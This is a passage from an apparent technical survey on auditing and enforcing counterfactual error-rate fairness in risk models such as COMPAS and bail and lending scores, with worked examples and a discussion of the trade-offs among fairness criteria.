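An audit can report the error rates for the outcome it used, provided it names that outcome. Court data can support the claim that "the model flags 35% of people who would not be rearrested if released." Replacing "be rearrested" with "reoffend" adds a claim about policing. The auditor should also ask why the developers chose the outcome. Guerdan (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, who weighed validity against simplicity, predictability and the resources a measure required. Some switched to another outcome when the first proved hard to predict.

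Auditors can sometimes compare cFNRs between groups without knowing how many crimes go undetected. If false arrests are negligible and police catch flagged and unflagged offenders equally often within each group, the measured cFNR is correct whatever β is, but the auditor has to defend both conditions.

If α and β are constant within a group, the data also limit how large they can be. In that case, α can't exceed the lowest recorded risk, and β can't exceed one minus the highest. For example, if police rearrest 70% of the riskiest kind of defendant, β is at most 30%. Estimating α and β is much harder than finding these limits. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova tried two standard estimators of β on white defendants in the COMPAS data. One gave 12% to 18%, depending on the model, and the other gave about 55%. The researchers attribute the disagreement to unrealistic assumptions and weak predictive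 models.

An auditor can instead report how unequal detection would have to be to change the audit's conclusion. In the policing example, the measured gap disappears if police catch offenders twice as often in the heavily policed group, and reverses if the ratio is higher. Even without knowing either detection rate, a criminologist may be able to judge whether a ratio of two is plausible.

Sometimes nobody can learn the true outcome, as when doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest from a patient who might have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) trained models using several equally defensible ways of filling in such outcomes. The models performed similarly on patients with known outcomes but made drastically different predictions for the others, so performance on the known cases can't show which labels were right. Experts can guess the missing outcomes, as in *Learning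 Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, but their guesses have their own α and β, which no follow-up can measure.

In such cases, *Causal Humility* (2026) argues that "unresolved" is a legitimate finding if the auditor says what is unresolved, why it matters and what evidence could reduce the uncertainty. It adds that doubt about serious discrimination may justify precaution rather than inaction. For a bail model, the most useful evidence would be a confidential survey of released defendants about their offenses, with enough people in every combination of group and flag to estimate β for each. Existing surveys are a poor substitute because, as Fogliato and colleagues note, most cover young people in a few places.

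## Can a model be given equal counterfactual error rates, and should it be?

An institution whose audit finds a gap in cFPR or cFNR can try to remove it. The easiest way is to keep the existing model and change some of its flags at random. Hardt and colleagues proposed this for recorded outcomes, and Mishler and colleagues adapted it to $Y^0$.

### Flipping some of the flags

The method uses four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original flag. Let $\theta_{a,s}$ be the probability that a member of group a with original flag s ends up flagged. Setting $\theta_{a,0}=0$ and $\theta_{a,1}=1$ leaves the group's flags as they were. In general, the new error rates are:

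$$\text{cFPR}' = \theta_{a,0}(1-\text{cFPR}) + \theta_{a,1}\,\text{cFPR}$$

$$\text{cFNR}' = (1-\theta_{a,0})\,\text{cFNR} + (1-\theta_{a,1})(1-\text{cFNR})$$

(The extended version of the paper has $\theta_{a,1}$ where the second formula needs $1-\theta_{a,1}$.)

The designer chooses the largest acceptable gaps, $\epsilon^+$ for cFPR and $\epsilon^-$ for cFNR, and the weights $w^+$ and $w^-$ for the two kinds of mistake. Writing S′ for the new flag, the method then minimizes

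$$w^+P(S'=1,Y^0=0) + w^-P(S'=0,Y^0=1)$$

while keeping both gaps within their limits. Everything here is linear in the four probabilities, so this is a linear program, which software solves almost instantly. The inputs are doubly robust estimates of the original model's error rates.

Suppose the court in the bail example counts a false negative as twice as bad as a false positive and allows no gap between the two groups' counterfactual error rates. If those rates are estimated assuming unconfoundedness, the solution is to clear a randomly chosen 9.7% of the flagged defendants in group A and flag a randomly chosen 9.9% of the unflagged defendants in group B.

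| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cFPR | 35.0% | 31.6% | 24.1% | 31.6% |
| cFNR | 23.6% | 31.0% | 34.5% | 31.0% |
| Flagged people who would offend | 50.0% | 50.0% | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Mistakes per 1,000 people | 314 | 314 | 266 | 315 |

Group A gets 23 fewer wrong flags and 23 more missed offenders, while group B gets 57 more wrong flags and 8 fewer missed offenders. Equalizing the error rates therefore adds a net 49 mistakes per 2,000 defendants, all in group B.

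The result depends heavily on how the court weights the two kinds of mistake. If it counted them equally, the method would flag nobody. That rule makes 554 mistakes per 2,000 people, fewer than the original model's 580, and it satisfies counterfactual equalized odds because its cFPR is 0% and its cFNR is 100% in both groups. If the court counted a false negative as more than about 5.8 times as bad as a false positive, the method would flag everybody. It flags some defendants and not others only for weights between about 1.2 and 5.8.

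### The adjusted COMPAS and Allegheny models

Mishler and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS with both limits at 0.05 and equal weights.

| | Original | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| cFPR, Black defendants | 43% | 39% |
| cFPR, white defendants | 24% | 42% |
| cFNR, Black defendants | 30% | 36% |
| cFNR, white defendants | 53% | 41% |
| Share of defendants misclassified | 36% | 39% |

The adjustment changes 9% of all ratings. It lowers the rating of 9% of the Black defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk and raises the rating of 23% of the white defendants whom it rated low risk. Across all 5,278 defendants in the file, about 165 Black defendants would move to low risk and 320 white defendants to high risk. About seven in ten of the white defendants with low scores had no new offence on record, so most of the new high-risk ratings would be mistakes.

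The estimated gaps are now 3 points in cFPR and 5 points in cFNR, although the 95% intervals extend to about 10 and 12 points. Nearly all of the reduction in the cFPR gap comes from flagging more harmless white defendants, since the rate for Black defendants falls by only 4 points. Removing both gaps entirely would require flipping almost 20% of the scores and would raise the misclassified share to about 40%.

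Mishler and colleagues present this as a small loss in performance, and on average it is. But the people who bear the loss are chosen at random. Two white defendants with identical records could receive different labels, and neither could learn anything from the reason. The method also needs each defendant's race to assign the label. As Corbett-Davies and Goel explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), US constitutional law treats government decisions based explicitly on race as presumptively suspect, though courts allow some exceptions.

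The problem with weights arose when Mishler and colleagues applied the method to the Allegheny hotline. The original model was already close to fair, so they tightened both limits to 0.01. The adjusted model flagged almost no families when they weighted false positives more than 1.5 times as heavily as false negatives, and every family when they weighted false negatives more than twice as heavily as false positives. A county that considers a missed case of abuse three times as bad as a needless investigation would therefore get a model that recommends investigating every call.

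This happens because the adjustment uses only each person's group and flag. It can't distinguish borderline cases from obvious ones, so among people with the same group and flag, it has to choose at random whose flag to change. Its great practical advantage is that it works on a proprietary tool whose inputs and code only the company can see. An agency that can train its own model has better options, and Mishler and colleagues recommend that it use them.

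### Building fairness into training

Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *FADE*, combine several predictors into one. The ingredients can be an existing risk score, newly trained models, or simple functions of the covariates. The final score f is a weighted sum of them, and the method picks the weights that minimize

$$E[(f-Y^0)^2] + \lambda_1 G_0^2 + \lambda_2 G_1^2$$

$G_0$ is the gap between the groups in average score among people with $Y^0=0$, and $G_1$ is the same gap among people with $Y^0=1$. The penalties λ determine how much accuracy the designer will give up to shrink each gap. In estimation, the doubly robust pseudo-outcome φ replaces the missing $Y^0$, so the method needs the same three causal assumptions as an audit.

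The best weights have an explicit formula, so a designer can compute thousands of models with different penalties and compare the full range of trade-offs before choosing one. The designer can also cap the gaps and maximize accuracy, or cap the error and minimize the gaps. Unlike the flipping method, FADE gives the same score to everybody with the same inputs. Mishler and Kennedy report that it substantially improved both the fairness and the accuracy of COMPAS. Both could improve only because COMPAS was not the best available predictor of $Y^0$.

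Equal average scores don't guarantee equal error rates once the institution applies a threshold. Suppose every harmless person in one group scores 0.3, while half of the harmless people in another score 0.1 and half score 0.5. Both averages are 0.3, but a threshold of 0.4 flags none of the harmless people in the first group and half of those in the second. A designer who needs equal cFPRs has to check who is flagged as well as the average scores.

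Designers often find it hard to say how large a disparity is acceptable, but a bank usually knows what default rate it can tolerate. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, therefore start with a performance requirement. They take all the models in a given class that have an average error close to the existing model's, and search this "set of good models" for the smallest and largest disparity.

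For COMPAS, they searched among simple models based on age and number of prior offences whose error on the training data was at most 1% larger than that of COMPAS. The table gives the average score of Black defendants minus that of white defendants, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Smallest gap | Largest gap | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| No new offence on record | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |
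| New offence on record | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |

COMPAS has a larger gap than any of these models on all three measures. Among people with no new offence, the best alternative has a gap one quarter the size of COMPAS's, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the smallest gaps in the last two rows are still above zero, so eliminating these gaps would probably require a less accurate model, at least within this class.

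These gaps are based on recorded outcomes, not on $Y^0$. The researchers assumed that time in jail has no effect on reoffending, citing a counterfactual audit that had reached equivalent conclusions. They did not correct for the absence of defendants who remained in jail.

They did correct for missing outcomes in an experiment with 7,414 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only 44.9% of the applications became loans, so they simulated outcomes for everyone and hid those of the unfunded applicants. They then estimated default risk from the funded loans and used the estimates as outcomes for the rest. Here they measured disparity as the difference in average predicted risk between disadvantaged regions and other regions. Models trained with these estimates had smaller disparities than the benchmark and ranked applicants about as well. When they tested the models only on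 funded applicants, every model's disparity looked smaller than it was.

### Does a less discriminatory model exist?

The same search is useful under US disparate-impact law, where a practice that harms a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. A business necessity defense fails if a less discriminatory procedure would have served the employer as well. Such an alternative is harder to find when outcomes are missing, because the accuracy of both the existing model and the alternative is uncertain.

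*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, by Yiqi Liu, Francesca Molinari and Amilcar Velez, addresses this case. A model is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no other model is at least as good on accuracy for each group and on the gap between groups, and better on at least one of these. Whether a model is on the frontier depends on the missing outcomes, and the comparison has to assume the same outcomes for every model.

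For yes-or-no models, Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that if no way of filling in the missing outcomes puts the existing model on the frontier, there is a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups, with no larger gap between them, whatever those outcomes were. If the better alternative instead depended on the missing outcomes, a regulator would have nothing definite to recommend.

The worst-case check described earlier can show that a rival model is more accurate even when some outcomes are missing. Suppose an existing lending model and its rival disagree about 110 applicants in each group. The rival is right about 60 of them, the existing model is right about 20, and the other 30 have no recorded outcome. Even if the existing model were right about all 30, it would be right about only 50 applicants in each group, compared with the rival's 60.

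This result requires no assumption about past decisions, but its fairness measure is the gap in flag rates. cFPR and cFNR are harder to handle because their denominators also depend on the missing outcomes. If unconfoundedness and positivity hold, the data identify the frontier exactly for many other measures, and the paper provides an estimator and a test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The current draft, from October 2026, is preliminary and does not apply its methods to real data.

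### Keeping the rates equal over time

A model that is fair at launch may not stay fair. A refused applicant can't build a credit history, so today's refusals affect who looks creditworthy next year. They also determine which outcomes a bank has for retraining the model. Valdrighi and colleagues study a bank that fills in the missing outcomes with predictions and must keep the true gap below a limit ω in every period.

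For equal opportunity, the distortion in a group's measured approval rate is $r\epsilon/q$. Here r is the group's refusal rate, ε is how much, on average, the predictions overstate repayment among refused applicants, and q is the share of the group that counts as creditworthy after the bank fills in the outcomes. If v is the larger of the two groups' distortions, the true gap is guaranteed to be below ω when both the measured gap and the difference between the distortions are below $(1-v)\omega/2$.

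Suppose a bank refuses 40% of one group and 10% of the other, its predictions are 5 points too optimistic for refused applicants in both groups, and q is 80%. The distortions are then 2.5% for the first group and 0.6% for the second. To guarantee a true gap below 10 points, the bank must keep the measured gap below 4.9 points.

Valdrighi and colleagues bound the unobserved ε by reweighting applicants whom the bank approved under any of its earlier policies. This again assumes that the recorded features explain past decisions. Their learning algorithm favors approving some applicants whose outcomes are uncertain, because this tightens the bound. In partly simulated environments, it came close to the fairness and performance of an algorithm with access to every outcome.

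### The argument for equal rates

These methods show that designers can bring the rates close together, though with trade-offs. Whether they should is disputed. Mishler and colleagues defend equal rates because of their effect on decisions. They argue that the judge's detention decision is what matters to a defendant, and that a harmless Black defendant should be no more likely to be detained than a harmless white one. Formally, they want $D \perp A \mid Y^0$.

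Suppose the judge decides on the basis of the flag S and other information U, such as what the lawyers say in court. If the model satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, and if

$$U \perp (S,A) \mid Y^0,$$

then the decisions satisfy $D \perp A \mid Y^0$ too. Neither demographic parity nor predictive parity offers such a guarantee.

The condition on U is demanding because, among people with the same $Y^0$, the other information must be unrelated to both the flag and the group. Suppose a model flags 30% of harmless defendants in each of two groups, and the judge jails flagged defendants who have no fixed address. If half of the harmless flagged defendants in one group lack an address and only a fifth do in the other, the judge jails 15% of harmless defendants in the first group and 6% in the second, even though the model's error rates are equal.

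Mishler and colleagues reply that the disparity will be small if the condition nearly holds or if the judge relies mainly on the flag. But they cite evidence that judges have little faith in recidivism predictions, and if a judge ignores the flag, its fairness doesn't make the judge's decisions fairer. They conclude that fairness in decisions should take priority over fairness in predictions, and that which criterion leads to fairer decisions is an empirical question.

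### Groups with different distributions of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel object that an accurate model should produce unequal error rates when the distribution of risk differs across groups. In the following invented example, the model predicts each person's risk exactly and flags people whose risk is above 50%.

| Per 1,000 people | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, not flagged | 500 | 800 |
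| 60% risk, flagged | 500 | 200 |
| cFPR | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| cFNR | 25.0% | 57.1% |

The model treats any two people with the same risk the same way, yet its cFPR is three times as high in the first group. The gap arises because an error rate averages over everyone in a group, including many people far from the threshold. Statisticians call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. To close the gap, the designer would have to treat people with equal risk differently.

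*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) considers equalizing false negative rates in diabetes screening, taking screening to be worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. At that threshold, doctors would miss fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes, but a larger share of white patients with the disease. One way to equalize the false negative rates, at 0.7%, is to screen white patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5%. Some members of both groups would then get worse care, because white patients with a 1% risk would be screened when it isn't worthwhile for them, and Asian patients with a 2% risk would miss worthwhile screening.

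Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. They allow exceptions, such as a college that benefits from a diverse student body or a lender concerned with the long-run distribution of wealth. Missing outcomes are a problem for their rule too, because a bank can't treat equally risky applicants equally unless it knows the risk of applicants like those it used to refuse.

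Defenders of error rates can also point out that "risk" depends on the information the model uses. Suppose two groups of loan applicants are identical, with half of each at 20% risk of default and half at 60%. A lender uses the full credit history of applicants in the first group but only the neighborhood of applicants in the second, so it gives everyone in the second group a risk of 40%. Both sets of scores are correct on average. If the lender refuses everyone above 35%, it wrongly refuses a third of the creditworthy applicants in the first group and all of them in the second. Comparing error rates reveals this discrimination, which an audit would miss if it checked only that the threshold was the same for both groups and the scores were accurate on average.

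Corbett-Davies and Goel also use an example of this kind, based on the illegal practice of *redlining*, to show that calibration is a weak guarantee of fairness. However, they would require better risk estimates rather than equal error rates. The two positions are compatible for an auditor, who can treat a gap in cFPR as a reason to check whether the model has less information about one group. The answer determines whether anything needs fixing.

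### Equal rates or equal meaning?

A judge who sees a flag may assume that it means the same thing for every defendant. Predictive parity requires this, and it generally conflicts with equal error rates. If n is the share of a group that would have the adverse outcome under the baseline decision and p is the share of flagged people who would, then

$$\text{cFPR} = \frac{n}{1-n}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot(1-\text{cFNR})$$

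If two groups have the same p and the same cFNR but different values of n, their cFPRs must differ unless the flag is perfect or catches nobody. Replacing Y with $Y^0$ does not remove this conflict.

In the bail example, 31.4% of group A and 23.9% of group B would offend if released. Before the adjustment, a flag indicated almost the same risk in both groups, since 50% of flagged defendants in group A and 46% in group B would offend. After the adjustment, the figures were 50% and 41%, so a judge who treated all flags alike would be too harsh on flagged defendants in group B.

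The conflict is unavoidable only when the criteria require exact equality. Mishler and Kennedy found that a model can sometimes come close to satisfying several criteria at once with little loss of accuracy, so a designer should measure the trade-off rather than assume it is severe. Its severity will depend largely on how far apart the groups' base rates are.

### Are policies with equal rates worse for everyone?

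Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, turn the objection into a theorem. They consider a college that can admit at most a fixed share of its applicants. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if the college could adopt another policy that every decision-maker in some set strictly prefers. The theorem concerns policies that satisfy counterfactual equalized odds exactly, and it has four main conditions:

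- Each decision-maker assigns a value to admitting any given applicant and judges a policy by the total value of the people it admits.
- The decision-makers agree on which applicants have a positive value and on how applicants within the same group rank. They can disagree about how much weight to give one group relative to another.
- The values are spread continuously, so no sizeable block of applicants shares exactly the same value.
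- Each group can contain applicants who are worth admitting.

Under these conditions, for almost every possible distribution of applicants and outcomes, every policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here: the exceptions exist, but they are as rare as hitting one exact point with a dart. (Admission reveals whether a student would graduate, so it plays the part of the baseline decision. The proof also covers the other potential outcome, and a version holds for recorded outcomes.)

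In the proof, an efficient policy ranks applicants within each group and admits those above a threshold, so with two groups the college chooses two thresholds. These must satisfy three equations: admission rates must be equal across groups among applicants who would graduate, equal across groups among those who would not, and the number admitted must match the available places. Two thresholds can satisfy all three equations only by coincidence, and after a slight change in the distribution of applicants, no pair of thresholds would.

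In a simulation of college admissions with 100,000 applicants, one group had fewer educational opportunities and lower average test scores. The best policy with equal counterfactual error rates produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than another policy available to the college.

The theorem is a strong argument against writing exact equality into a decision rule, but a much weaker one against an audit, which measures a gap without requiring the institution to remove it. The theorem implies that nearly every efficient policy has unequal rates, so an auditor cannot conclude from a gap alone that a policy is wasteful or discriminatory. A gap does not show that a policy is efficient either. A college that read applicants' files carelessly would also have unequal rates, and many other policies would dominate its own.

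The theorem has limited force because it doesn't estimate how much better the alternative is, and the loss could be trivial. It also covers only exact equality, while a tolerance of several points can leave room for efficient policies. In the COMPAS search, most of the gap disappeared with almost no loss, and only removing the last part seemed to require a large one.

The more basic limitation is that the first condition excludes anyone who cares about the error rates themselves, for instance because they think a harmless person's chance of going to jail shouldn't depend on race. Such a person doesn't just add up the values of individual decisions, and might accept a slightly worse total in exchange for equal error rates. Liu, Molinari and Velez allow for this preference by letting a policymaker value a smaller gap between groups, so their frontier can include models that narrow the gap but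 are less accurate for both groups.

Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather have institutions state their goals, including any preference for diversity, and choose the policy with the best expected results. They acknowledge that this requires two difficult steps, estimating the effects of decisions and getting people to reveal their preferences. It would also require estimating $Y^0$ for people who never received the baseline decision, so it needs the same causal assumptions as the audits it might replace.

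### Should the audit use one potential outcome or both?

Rates based on $Y^0$ alone ignore who would benefit from the intervention, which can hide unequal treatment of two groups. Suppose 200 students in each group would fail without a tutor, and tutoring would prevent half of them from failing. A school tutors 100 of the 200 in each group, so the cFNR of its decisions is 50% in both and it passes the audit. But if it happens to choose the 100 who can benefit in one group and the 100 who can't in the other, tutoring prevents 100 failures in the first group and none in the second.

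Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose a criterion that takes account of both potential outcomes. *Principal fairness* holds if, among people with the same $Y^0$ and the same $Y^1$, the decision is unrelated to group. They illustrate it with two hypothetical groups of 500 arrestees:

| If released / if detained | First group: detained | Second group: detained |
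|---|---|---|
| Offends / offends ("dangerous") | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Offends / does not ("preventable") | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Does not / offends ("backlash") | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Does not / does not ("safe") | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The judge satisfies principal fairness, since the detention rates in each row are equal. But among people who would offend if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 (66%) in the first group and 160 of 260 (62%) in the second. Among those who would not, the rates are 29% and 25%. These differences mean the judge fails counterfactual equalized odds. They arise because the first group contains relatively more "dangerous" people, whom the judge detains most often.

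Principal fairness and counterfactual equalized odds coincide if $Y^1$ is the same for everyone. This is true in an audit of loan defaults, because a refused applicant can't default, so the auditor can use either criterion. The choice would matter if the bank cared about the applicant's household finances, which a refusal also affects. More generally, principal fairness implies counterfactual equalized odds if $Y^1$ is unrelated to group among people with the same $Y^0$.

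Mishler and colleagues say that criteria like theirs can't use both potential outcomes because nobody observes both for the same person. Imai and Jiang show that an auditor can still recover rates that depend on both outcomes under stronger assumptions. Unconfoundedness must hold for $Y^1$ as well as $Y^0$, and the intervention must never cause the adverse outcome. The second assumption, a form of monotonicity, rules out the "backlash" row.

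Let $m_0$ be the share of a group that would offend if the judge released everyone, and $m_1$ the share that would offend if the judge detained everyone. Under these assumptions, $1-m_0$ of the group is safe, $m_1$ is dangerous, and the remaining $m_0-m_1$ is preventable. The share of preventable people whom the judge detains is

$$\frac{m_0-P(Y=1)}{m_0-m_1}$$

with every quantity computed within the group. If 40% would offend after release, 10% would offend after detention, and the records show that 25% did offend, the judge prevented 15 of a possible 30 offences per 100 people. The judge therefore detained half of the preventable group.

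This calculation goes wrong if detention makes some people more dangerous, for instance because they lose their jobs while in jail. In the records, each offence that detention causes cancels out one that it prevents, so the formula no longer isolates the preventable group. The criterion that accounts most fully for an intervention's effects therefore assumes that none of them are harmful. An auditor might accept this assumption more readily for a tutoring program than for a jail.

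Principal fairness can also be used to assess how a score influences human decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, which covers the trial in Dane County, compares the largest difference between groups in each row with and without the score. If the difference is smaller with the score, the score has made the judge's decisions fairer to people of that type. The Pareto objection also applies to principal fairness, since Nilforoshan and colleagues prove, under similar conditions, that policies satisfying it exactly are almost always dominated.
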